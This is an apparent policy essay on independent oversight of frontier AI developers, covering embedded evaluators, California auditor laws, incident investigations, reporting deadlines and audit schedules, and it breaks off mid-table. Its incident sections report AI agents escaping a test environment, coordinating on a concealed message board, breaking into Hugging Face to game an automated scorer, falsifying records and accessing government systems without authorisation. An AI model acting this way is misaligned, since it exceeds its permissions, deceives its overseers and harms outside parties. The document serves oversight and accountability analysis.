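The right to publish was difficult to settle. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI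 denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position.

A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

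Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. It says it will generally try to share such details when the need is great enough. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are much better than those for the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) could publish only with OpenAI's approval, as with GPT-5. But when METR disputes a redaction, readers learn only that something may be missing and can't weigh the evidence themselves, which was already a problem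 with METR's heavily redacted October assessment.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR has the highest, and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio has the lowest, in which evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before deciding what Faculty could see or how it would report.

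### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI had already tried embedding on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The researchers read internal code and documents under escort, on devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Besides the flaw that agents could have used to hide their actions, they found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

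The pilot is good evidence for deep access, since two people found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. But the researchers had not verified OpenAI's patches when they reported. With standing access instead of a visit, they could have gone back to check them.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR can set its own priorities within one large training run, but Mother Jones notes that OpenAI admits the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

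| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk assessors can see | Findings without approval, subject to redactions it can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential information |
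| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety-case documents, for six weeks | Findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though thezvi quotes a clause that lets Apollo disclose when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who approach the team but aren't on an approved list. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, so they might miss a disagreement that never reached a formal document.

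OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but these pilots still fall far short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. They are closer to long reviews with fixed dates, held on the company's premises. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, so staff know when to prepare and when they can relax. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow it with a stay of about eight weeks in early 2027, including access to information on how test results inform release decisions.

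Employees may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. The three maintain that they acted within their duties, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that one, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. An outsider can't easily tell who is right, but even a justified dismissal can make other employees cautious. Written permission to speak to evaluators, with a simple procedure for sensitive subjects, would help.

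### California's auditor laws and executive order

Companies can end these voluntary arrangements or narrow them when they come up for renewal. California has taken some steps that could lead to a stronger system. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, which Mondaq summarises, but neither requires an AI company to hire an auditor.

The first law, AB 1405, regulates audits of whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct these audits. Auditors must have no interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. Each report must describe whether the company followed its own safety standards, which none of OpenAI's four November agreements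 cover.

AB 1405 also forbids auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. An embedded evaluator could easily break this rule, for example by helping engineers redesign a monitor in March and then judging it in June. A team that expects to both help with designs and evaluate them needs to assign these tasks to different people, and perhaps to different organisations.

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". In a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, the fact that the company had an audit under this law is relevant but not conclusive.

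Newsom's executive order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, brought forward parts of the timetable, so the state must publish its criteria for the credential by 1 May 2027. It also directed the state's Government Operations Agency to work with national experts on recommendations, due on 16 November 2026, about whether placing these organisations inside frontier developers would be feasible and effective. The recommendations are also to cover independent verification of companies' frameworks and risk assessments, a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models, and wider reporting of incidents in which people lose control of an AI system.

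A legal duty to admit evaluators would make it harder for a company to exclude them after an unwelcome report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly, also thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests held only for show. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy the law. An evaluator might then have a legal right to enter the company but find few employees willing to explain anything.

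### Keeping evaluators independent

Evaluators who work inside a company every day can start to share its employees' assumptions. An evaluator may accept a weak test because she knows how hard her colleagues worked on it. She may also soften a criticism to keep her access. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

Payment adds to this pressure. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for Faculty's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have provided access and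 tokens, in effect free use of their models.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. She compares direct payment to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding. Pooling would end direct payment, but a company that still chose its own evaluators could keep choosing lenient ones, so whoever runs the pool should also choose the evaluators. Companies can also give several groups the same access, because a second group may report what the first has learned to overlook.

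Regulators in older industries rotate their inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and has long limited each one to seven years at a site. Bank regulators also place examiners inside large banks. Anthropic compares its own evaluators to these examiners but admits the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its regulator's examiners.

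Seven years would be too long at an AI company, given that ChatGPT was less than four years old when METR's team arrived at Anthropic. But frequent rotation wastes knowledge. If each of six evaluators needs three months to learn the company's systems and stays for one year, an average of 1.5 are still learning at any time. Two-year terms would halve that number. Two years with staggered departures therefore seems a reasonable starting point, because it limits how close any one person gets to the company and ensures that someone on the team remembers what staff promised earlier.

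### Protecting secrets

The companies fear that evaluators will carry valuable methods to rivals. Measures under discussion include having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR already separates its team at Anthropic from the rest of its staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Each protection has a drawback. An employee is less likely to describe a manager's mistake if another employee is listening. Restricting evaluators to one company prevents some leaks, but it worsens the shortage of evaluators and gives each team fewer companies to compare. A waiting period before an evaluator joins a rival or starts working on its premises would be less disruptive than constant observation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods among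 the company's protocols.

Some of a company's secrets are also evidence about risk. For example, a new training method might explain why a model has become harder to monitor, and a rule against disclosing any training method to evaluators would then block their investigation. The company could let one or two evaluators read the material in a secure room and allow the public report to state how the material affected their conclusion.

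### How much a small team can cover

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he contrasts METR's six people with the large, rotating teams inside big banks and predicts that METR's team will use most of its capacity to keep up with internal documents.

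The arithmetic supports him. Six people have about 120 working days a month in total. If they spend half on their own experiments and need two days to follow one decision properly, they can follow 30 decisions a month. A company training several models and updating its products every few weeks may make many more. The six reviewers could have AI agents do some of the reading, but when METR and Redwood relied heavily on agents in August, they found the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers.

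A team this size has to sample. It could follow every decision that removes a safeguard or gives a model much wider access, and choose some of the rest at random so that staff can't predict which it will examine. Automated alerts can help with the first group. The team should then report how many decisions it followed and how many it didn't, because readers may otherwise assume that people with employee-level access have seen everything.

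Finding enough qualified people to review every large developer at METR's level would probably be harder than finding the money. Even the deepest reviews would cost little compared with the billion dollars or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in AI safety over five years. A team of six at each of the four companies in METR's spring review would require 24 people with the right expertise, and more if reviewers rotated or each company had a second group.

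### When to issue a conclusion

A review with a set end date ends with a report, but an evaluator with standing access can keep delaying a report to run one more test or collect another week of logs. Meanwhile, the company can tell the public that outside evaluators are working there, and people may take the evaluators' silence for approval.

The usual reply is to publish on fixed dates. The day before Anthropic announced the access, METR proposed timely publication, along with private staff interviews and openness about redactions and limits on access. A team could publish every three months, whether or not it has found a serious fault, and state the date to which its conclusions apply. In the July pilot at OpenAI, the company was expanding its monitoring while the researchers worked, so they assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July.

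Their public summary came out 72 days after the pilot ended. Some delay is sensible when a report describes flaws that an attacker could use. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix problems before publication among OpenAI's principles for outside assessments. But the agreement needs a publication deadline, or a slow repair can keep a report private indefinitely. If the company hasn't fixed a flaw by then, the evaluators can publish the conclusion and withhold the technical details.

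Reports on a fixed schedule can still come too late for a particular decision, so the evaluators should also be able to send the board a private warning at any time. The next public report should state how many warnings they sent and how many the company has resolved.

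## Reviews after incidents

Even a company with on-site evaluators will have incidents, in which a model or a failed safeguard causes harm or nearly does. A review afterwards can use evidence that earlier reviews didn't have.

### What an incident adds

After an incident, testers can restart the model from any point in the transcript, whereas before release they have to guess which situations will bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic ran such restarts after its Mythos 5 model tried to attack a real software project during AISI's testing in July 2026. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83% of runs restarted from one point in the transcript. Three other models did so in 0 to 13% of runs, so the situation alone doesn't explain the behaviour.

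After an incident, the reviewer also knows that at least one safeguard failed. She can find out who set it up, who last tested it and why no later safeguard caught the problem. Before an incident, she might have to divide her time among fifty safeguards, any of which could be weak.

The third gain is that reviewers can see how the company's response plan worked in a real incident. They can learn from the records when the alert came, who answered it and how long the activity continued. A drill can measure how long a shutdown takes, but staff in a drill rarely have to decide whether ambiguous evidence justifies stopping an expensive run.

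A review after an incident comes too late to prevent the harm, which often falls on people who had no dealings with the company. Undetected incidents trigger no review. Hindsight also draws attention to whatever failed last. For example, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took the internal service they had exploited out of its research environment. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet through another gap.

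### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

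| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes the tests |
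| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with METR and Redwood Research for an outside investigation |
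| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to realise that its agents were responsible. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

The events before the attack are more troubling. By the June alert, two weeks before the break-in, agents had administrator access to the internal service, and responders correctly worked out that the agents were using it as a message board and a route through the network. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen signs of it in May. The leaders fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume, and agents were back on the internet about a day later.

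Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several missed signals, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) interprets the breach as a failure of incident response. The dates support that interpretation. OpenAI's monitoring worked in June, and people investigated what it found but underestimated its significance.

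A review after a near miss may help mainly by delaying the restart of testing. An outside reviewer called in on 5 July would have had six days before the break-in, too little time to finish a report. But she could have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, and recommended keeping the tests off until somebody had found out.

### What the outside investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist, who spent six days on its premises over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models,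 more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire light review.

The original plan allowed two days, and the extra visits made a considerable difference. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that read the message board and did nothing. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any contact with the board.

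The investigators then checked whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Any reviewer who depends on a company for records can run a similar check if she has two sets of records to compare.

The three investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use either. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several of the agents' errors, expect that others remain, and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

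The scope of the review was also narrow. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had handled the incident or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. The official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards.

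The decision not to stop the run in June therefore fell within the official dates, but the questions did not cover it. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the decision itself, but its report does not explain why staff made it, and no outsider had a mandate to find out.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators state that they marked every redaction important to their conclusions. The marked redactions include some details of how the main model was trained.

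METR had proposed a more thorough investigation shortly after the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. METR also wants them to establish how training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. The August report is an example of the narrower kind.

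### What they found and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an attempt to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they had already worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating. These agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that their cheating would pass.

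The remedy depends on what the agents want. If they want the answers, OpenAI can store those somewhere safer, but that won't stop an agent that already has the answer and wants to know how OpenAI will mark it. OpenAI could instead remove impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to give up. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A reviewer looking at the test plan in June could have asked for a list of the tasks the models had never solved.

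By 26 August, OpenAI's account also described agents trying to satisfy the scorer, though it still named looking up solutions as a main reason for their behaviour. OpenAI's report drew on the outside investigation, so it is hard to tell how much the company would have worked out alone. OpenAI added that its version of the scorer didn't include the check the agents expected, so attacking Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

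The investigators also told the public much more about the scale of the incident. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained records that agents had falsified. The falsified entries the investigators found were small experiments, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI's July statement and its updates mentioned none of this. Falsified records are a problem for reviewers in general, because most of their current methods assume that logs are accurate.

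OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model. Four days later it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. It also began writing a protocol for misbehaving models that sets fixed triggers for escalation, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and states who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. Under such a rule, on-call staff in June would have had to escalate the matter even if it didn't worry them.

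OpenAI is also building an automatic stop for unanswered alerts, but it would not have helped in June because someone answered that alert, as someone did in September.

OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Like its replay of the long-running model's failures, this tests the monitoring only on behaviour the company already knew about.

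### Incidents that take months to surface

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent gained access to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The developer learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The developer took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access, depending on when in August it found out, and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

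The Hugging Face attack came to light much faster because the victim noticed and announced it, which gave OpenAI something to compare with its own alert. When a victim doesn't report an incident, the developer usually has to find it in its own logs, which it may have no particular reason to search.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found the three break-ins that it disclosed at the end of July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the search missed because it left out a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August, about seven months after the incident, because they were gathering material for an outside review by METR.

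Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a scan that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what the four looked like.

Later in September, Anthropic detected further incidents. One of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* also mentions a false report of a killing sent to the Philadelphia police. The earlier scan may not have covered these transcripts, or Anthropic may have considered the events less serious than a break-in. Either way, a company can't assume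 that one large search has found every incident.

Triggering reviews when incidents are detected also discourages companies from looking for them. A company that searches carefully finds more incidents and has to undergo more reviews, while a careless one appears to have a clean record. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they report is therefore a mistake. If companies searched their logs on a fixed schedule and an outsider checked how the search works, they would gain less by not looking.

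Even a company that knows about an incident may not disclose it. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions OpenAI agents that hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public. If only the company can declare an incident, an outside review depends on its willingness to declare it.

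### Reporting deadlines in California and the EU

California's SB 53 and the European Union's rules set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| Rule | Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
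| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, to California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
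| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU reporting periods start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Every deadline in the table starts when someone at the company learns of the incident. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit could have shortened only the part of the delay after the developer found out. If the developer had also searched its logs every two weeks, and the first search after the access had caught it, the government would have known within 29 days instead of 84.

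SB 53 might not have applied to that case anyway. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Access to a health portal fits none of these unless something worse followed. Even the Hugging Face attack is debatable, because it injured nobody and the investigators thought the agents were trying to deceive a scorer. A report to a California office also wouldn't notify an Australian ministry that someone had accessed its system.

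The American federal government has started to demand more. After the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force issued a statement that companies must disclose and remedy incidents as a national security obligation, but it set no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force has asked an official at the Department of War to design the reporting process, and three federal agencies have published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force has 120 days from 4 October to make its recommendations, so they are due at the start of February 2027 (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

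The company writes each of these reports itself, so none of them is a third-party review. It decides what to emphasise and may know very little when the report is due. OpenAI identified its role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so a 15-day report would have been due on 4 August. The outside investigators had agreed their terms only six days earlier, and OpenAI's explanation of the motive was still incomplete. The AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so, but an incident report doesn't automatically lead to an evaluation. SB 53 doesn't require an outside investigation either. A company that wants one after every serious incident has to arrange it by contract.

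### How aviation investigates accidents

Aviation has a well-tested process for reviewing accidents once they are reported. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international agreement on civil aviation, the country where an accident happens normally opens an investigation. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final one within 12 months if they can. If they need longer, they publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. The rules also cover serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened.

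These investigations aim only to prevent further accidents. Annex 13 excludes assigning blame or liability, which is left to courts and regulators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical knowledge, but the Board determines the cause. American courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

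METR and Redwood published what they described as preliminary answers 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, which is close to aviation's timetable for a preliminary report. In aviation, the same investigators would then have gone on to examine how training had produced the behaviour and why the June alert led to so little, but the August agreement did not provide for a second stage.

On 9 September, Anthropic announced an arrangement for METR to investigate incidents. It initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that METR's November report on the company's research speed is separate from this investigation. METR does not appear to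 have published the results of the investigation yet.

Separating the investigation from blame would help AI reviewers too. The person who advised against stopping the June run probably knows better than anyone why continuing seemed reasonable at the time. They are more likely to explain it fully if they can't lose their job over it. OpenAI's technical report mentions that some of the company's outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were assisting its lawyers. Companies often hire investigators this way because it can keep the findings confidential. This is a sensible precaution against lawsuits, but outsiders may learn less as a result.

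The comparison with air-accident investigation has limits. A plane crash is very hard to hide, and investigators have legal powers to secure the wreckage. An AI company, by contrast, may be the only one that knows about an incident, and it holds nearly all the evidence. If regulators promised never to punish anything found in an investigation, a company could neglect its safeguards and face few consequences.

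A narrower protection would avoid this. Pilots in the United States can report near misses confidentially to a NASA scheme, and those who report promptly can escape a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a brief item on a software vendor's news page, reports that the task force has urged a similar approach for AI, in which agencies would limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, has also insisted that developers are responsible when their products hack someone. These positions are compatible if a company that reports promptly avoids a fine but still has to repair the damage it caused.

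A year is also too long to wait for a final report on an AI incident, because the company may have replaced the model twice by then. Preliminary findings within thirty days and final ones within about four months would be more useful.

### A procedure for the company and the reviewer

The agreement should list the events that trigger a review, including near misses. An outside review should always follow if a model enters someone else's system without permission or if weights leave the company's control. A near miss might be an agent that reaches a forbidden network and does nothing there, or a shutdown that takes longer than the company's limit. After a near miss, the reviewer could read the records within two days and decide whether to investigate further. A serious incident at another developer should trigger a search of the company's own logs, as the Hugging Face attack did at Anthropic.

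Blocked attempts are too common to review individually. At the rate GPT-6 Astra was flagged in OpenAI's coding simulation, a company running a million tasks a month would get more than 600 serious flags. The reviewer can read a random sample and every flag of a new kind. She should also see the alerts that staff dismissed, because otherwise the people who misjudge an alert also decide whether anyone else hears of it. She would have seen OpenAI's June alert this way.

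Before it starts repairs, the company should preserve its records, including the transcripts, the instructions given to the model, the monitoring alerts and the staff messages about them. OpenAI did well to keep the storage of the service it took offline on 5 July, but most of the transcripts that METR and Redwood received had small gaps, and none had times for individual actions. Agents may try to alter their own records, so the main copy should be on a system they can't reach. A company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days could not have found an incident like Anthropic's from January, so keeping them for two years would be safer. The company should also keep the model's weights in a secure environment where an investigator can run the model.

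The lead reviewer should have had no part in approving the activity that went wrong. Someone who accepted the safety case for a test has an interest in finding that no one could have foreseen its failure. Applying this rule takes some judgement because there are so few evaluators. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and later investigated an incident involving the same model. This seems acceptable as long as readers know about it, because METR had not approved the ExploitGym runs and the other model was responsible for most of the attack. A company can also sign a standby agreement with a reviewer before any incident. Such an agreement could have saved most of the nine days that OpenAI and its investigators needed to agree terms.

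The first findings should be published while they can still help other people protect themselves. OpenAI published its initial account a day after it made the connection, and added dated updates on 28 and 29 July, one of which disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services. This is a good model for interim findings, provided that each one separates what investigators have confirmed from what they suspect. OpenAI's early explanation of the motive shows how easily a plausible guess can look like a finding. The company should also tell affected organisations directly, within a day if possible, whatever the law requires.

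Finally, the reviewer should return to check the repairs. The company can give each recommendation an owner and a deadline, and the reviewer can visit after 30 days for urgent fixes and 90 days for the rest. She should try to reproduce the original failure and then a few similar ones, since the team may have fixed one gap and missed a related one. For the June alert, she would send the on-call staff a similar alert without warning and see whether they stop the run. The public report should list each fix as unverified until it passes such a test.

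## Drawing up a review schedule

A good schedule combines several kinds of date, because a company that reviews only incidents looks at what has already gone wrong, and reviewing only releases misses most of what happens between them. To choose the dates, Brundage and colleagues suggest examining each safety claim about as often as what it describes changes.

### Matching each review to its subject

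Under this rule, slow-changing parts of the company, such as its governance, safety culture and incident plans, get a deep review once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident triggers its own review. Software monitors whatever can change from day to day, such as the product's settings, its answers and how people use it.

Checking a single claim can require all of these. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot won't help anyone make a biological weapon. Software can check every hour that the filters are running. Before a release, a reviewer can test whether the new model gives dangerous help when someone gets past the filters. But only a reviewer who interviews managers and reads past launch decisions can judge whether the company would stop a launch over a bad result. Brundage and colleagues give a lead auditor the job of putting this evidence together.

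The authors accept that risk should affect the schedule too. The permissions on the system that stores a model's weights may stay the same for a year, but one mistake in them could be disastrous. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, corporate internal auditors typically examine high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Three years is a long time in AI. The paper cites an estimate that training compute doubles roughly every six months, which would make it 64 times larger after three years. A company can leave a low-risk area alone for that long only if someone checks each year that the risk is still low.

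### When a conclusion expires

Brundage and colleagues propose two ways to stop people from relying on old conclusions. The reviewer can give a conclusion an end date, or list the assumptions behind it and keep it in force only while they hold. Under the second method, called "live certification", the reviewer flags or downgrades the certification when an assumption changes, until someone reassesses it.

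Suppose a reviewer tests a model for three weeks and finds no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She records the model version and filter settings, and notes that customers can reach the model only through a chat window. Six weeks later, the company lets the model run code. Her conclusion may still hold, but nobody has tested the model with the new tool. On the day the tool goes live, the company should mark the conclusion as under review and stop citing it to customers until she has tested the new setup.

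A fixed end date is easier to manage because nobody has to watch for changes, but the date is partly a guess. Six months may be too long for a finding about a model that changes every few weeks. Live certification adapts to the pace of change, but it relies on the company or its software reporting every change. Using both is safer. A finding about a model might lapse after six months and a finding about governance after twelve, or earlier if one of the listed assumptions fails.

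Other industries already do something similar. Organisations with an information security certificate have to keep their controls working and correct weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation organisation has to apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. AI companies may change their products far more often, so their reviewers need a quick way to dismiss changes that don't matter.

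### What counts as a material change

Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding whether an error is large enough to matter, but AI reviewers have not agreed on any. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that sign it to update their report on a model if something has materially undermined the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Its examples include further post-training, new tools, extra computing power at the time of use, developments that cast doubt on the original tests, and a serious incident or near miss involving the same model or a similar one.

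If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it has to finish the update and the full risk assessment before it puts the changed model on the market. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's requirements far beyond current industry practice. But many of the examples apply only if the change is "material", so the company still has to decide which changes count as material.

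The company and the reviewer can agree in their contract how to handle most changes. The review should always reopen for a new base model, the removal of a safeguard, or a tool that lets the model act outside the product, but never for new prices or menu designs. For other changes, the company can run an agreed set of tests on the old and new versions and call the reviewer if a score changes by more than an agreed amount.

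The score difference that triggers a review has to be larger than the differences that chance produces. Suppose two versions of a model would each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run. If each answers its own set of 200 questions, their scores will differ by five points or more about a third of the time. With 2,000 questions each, this would almost never happen. A company that uses short tests and a tight threshold will call the reviewer needlessly so often that people will start to ignore the alerts.

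The company should compare each new version with the one the reviewer last examined. If a five-point gain triggers a review and each of six updates adds three points, comparing each update only with the previous one would trigger no review, even though the model has gained 18 points in total.

### Four levels of assurance

The value of a conclusion also depends on how thoroughly the reviewer investigated. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four assurance levels. Each level in the table includes the access provided at the levels before it. An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model.

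| Level and price | Duration | Access | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
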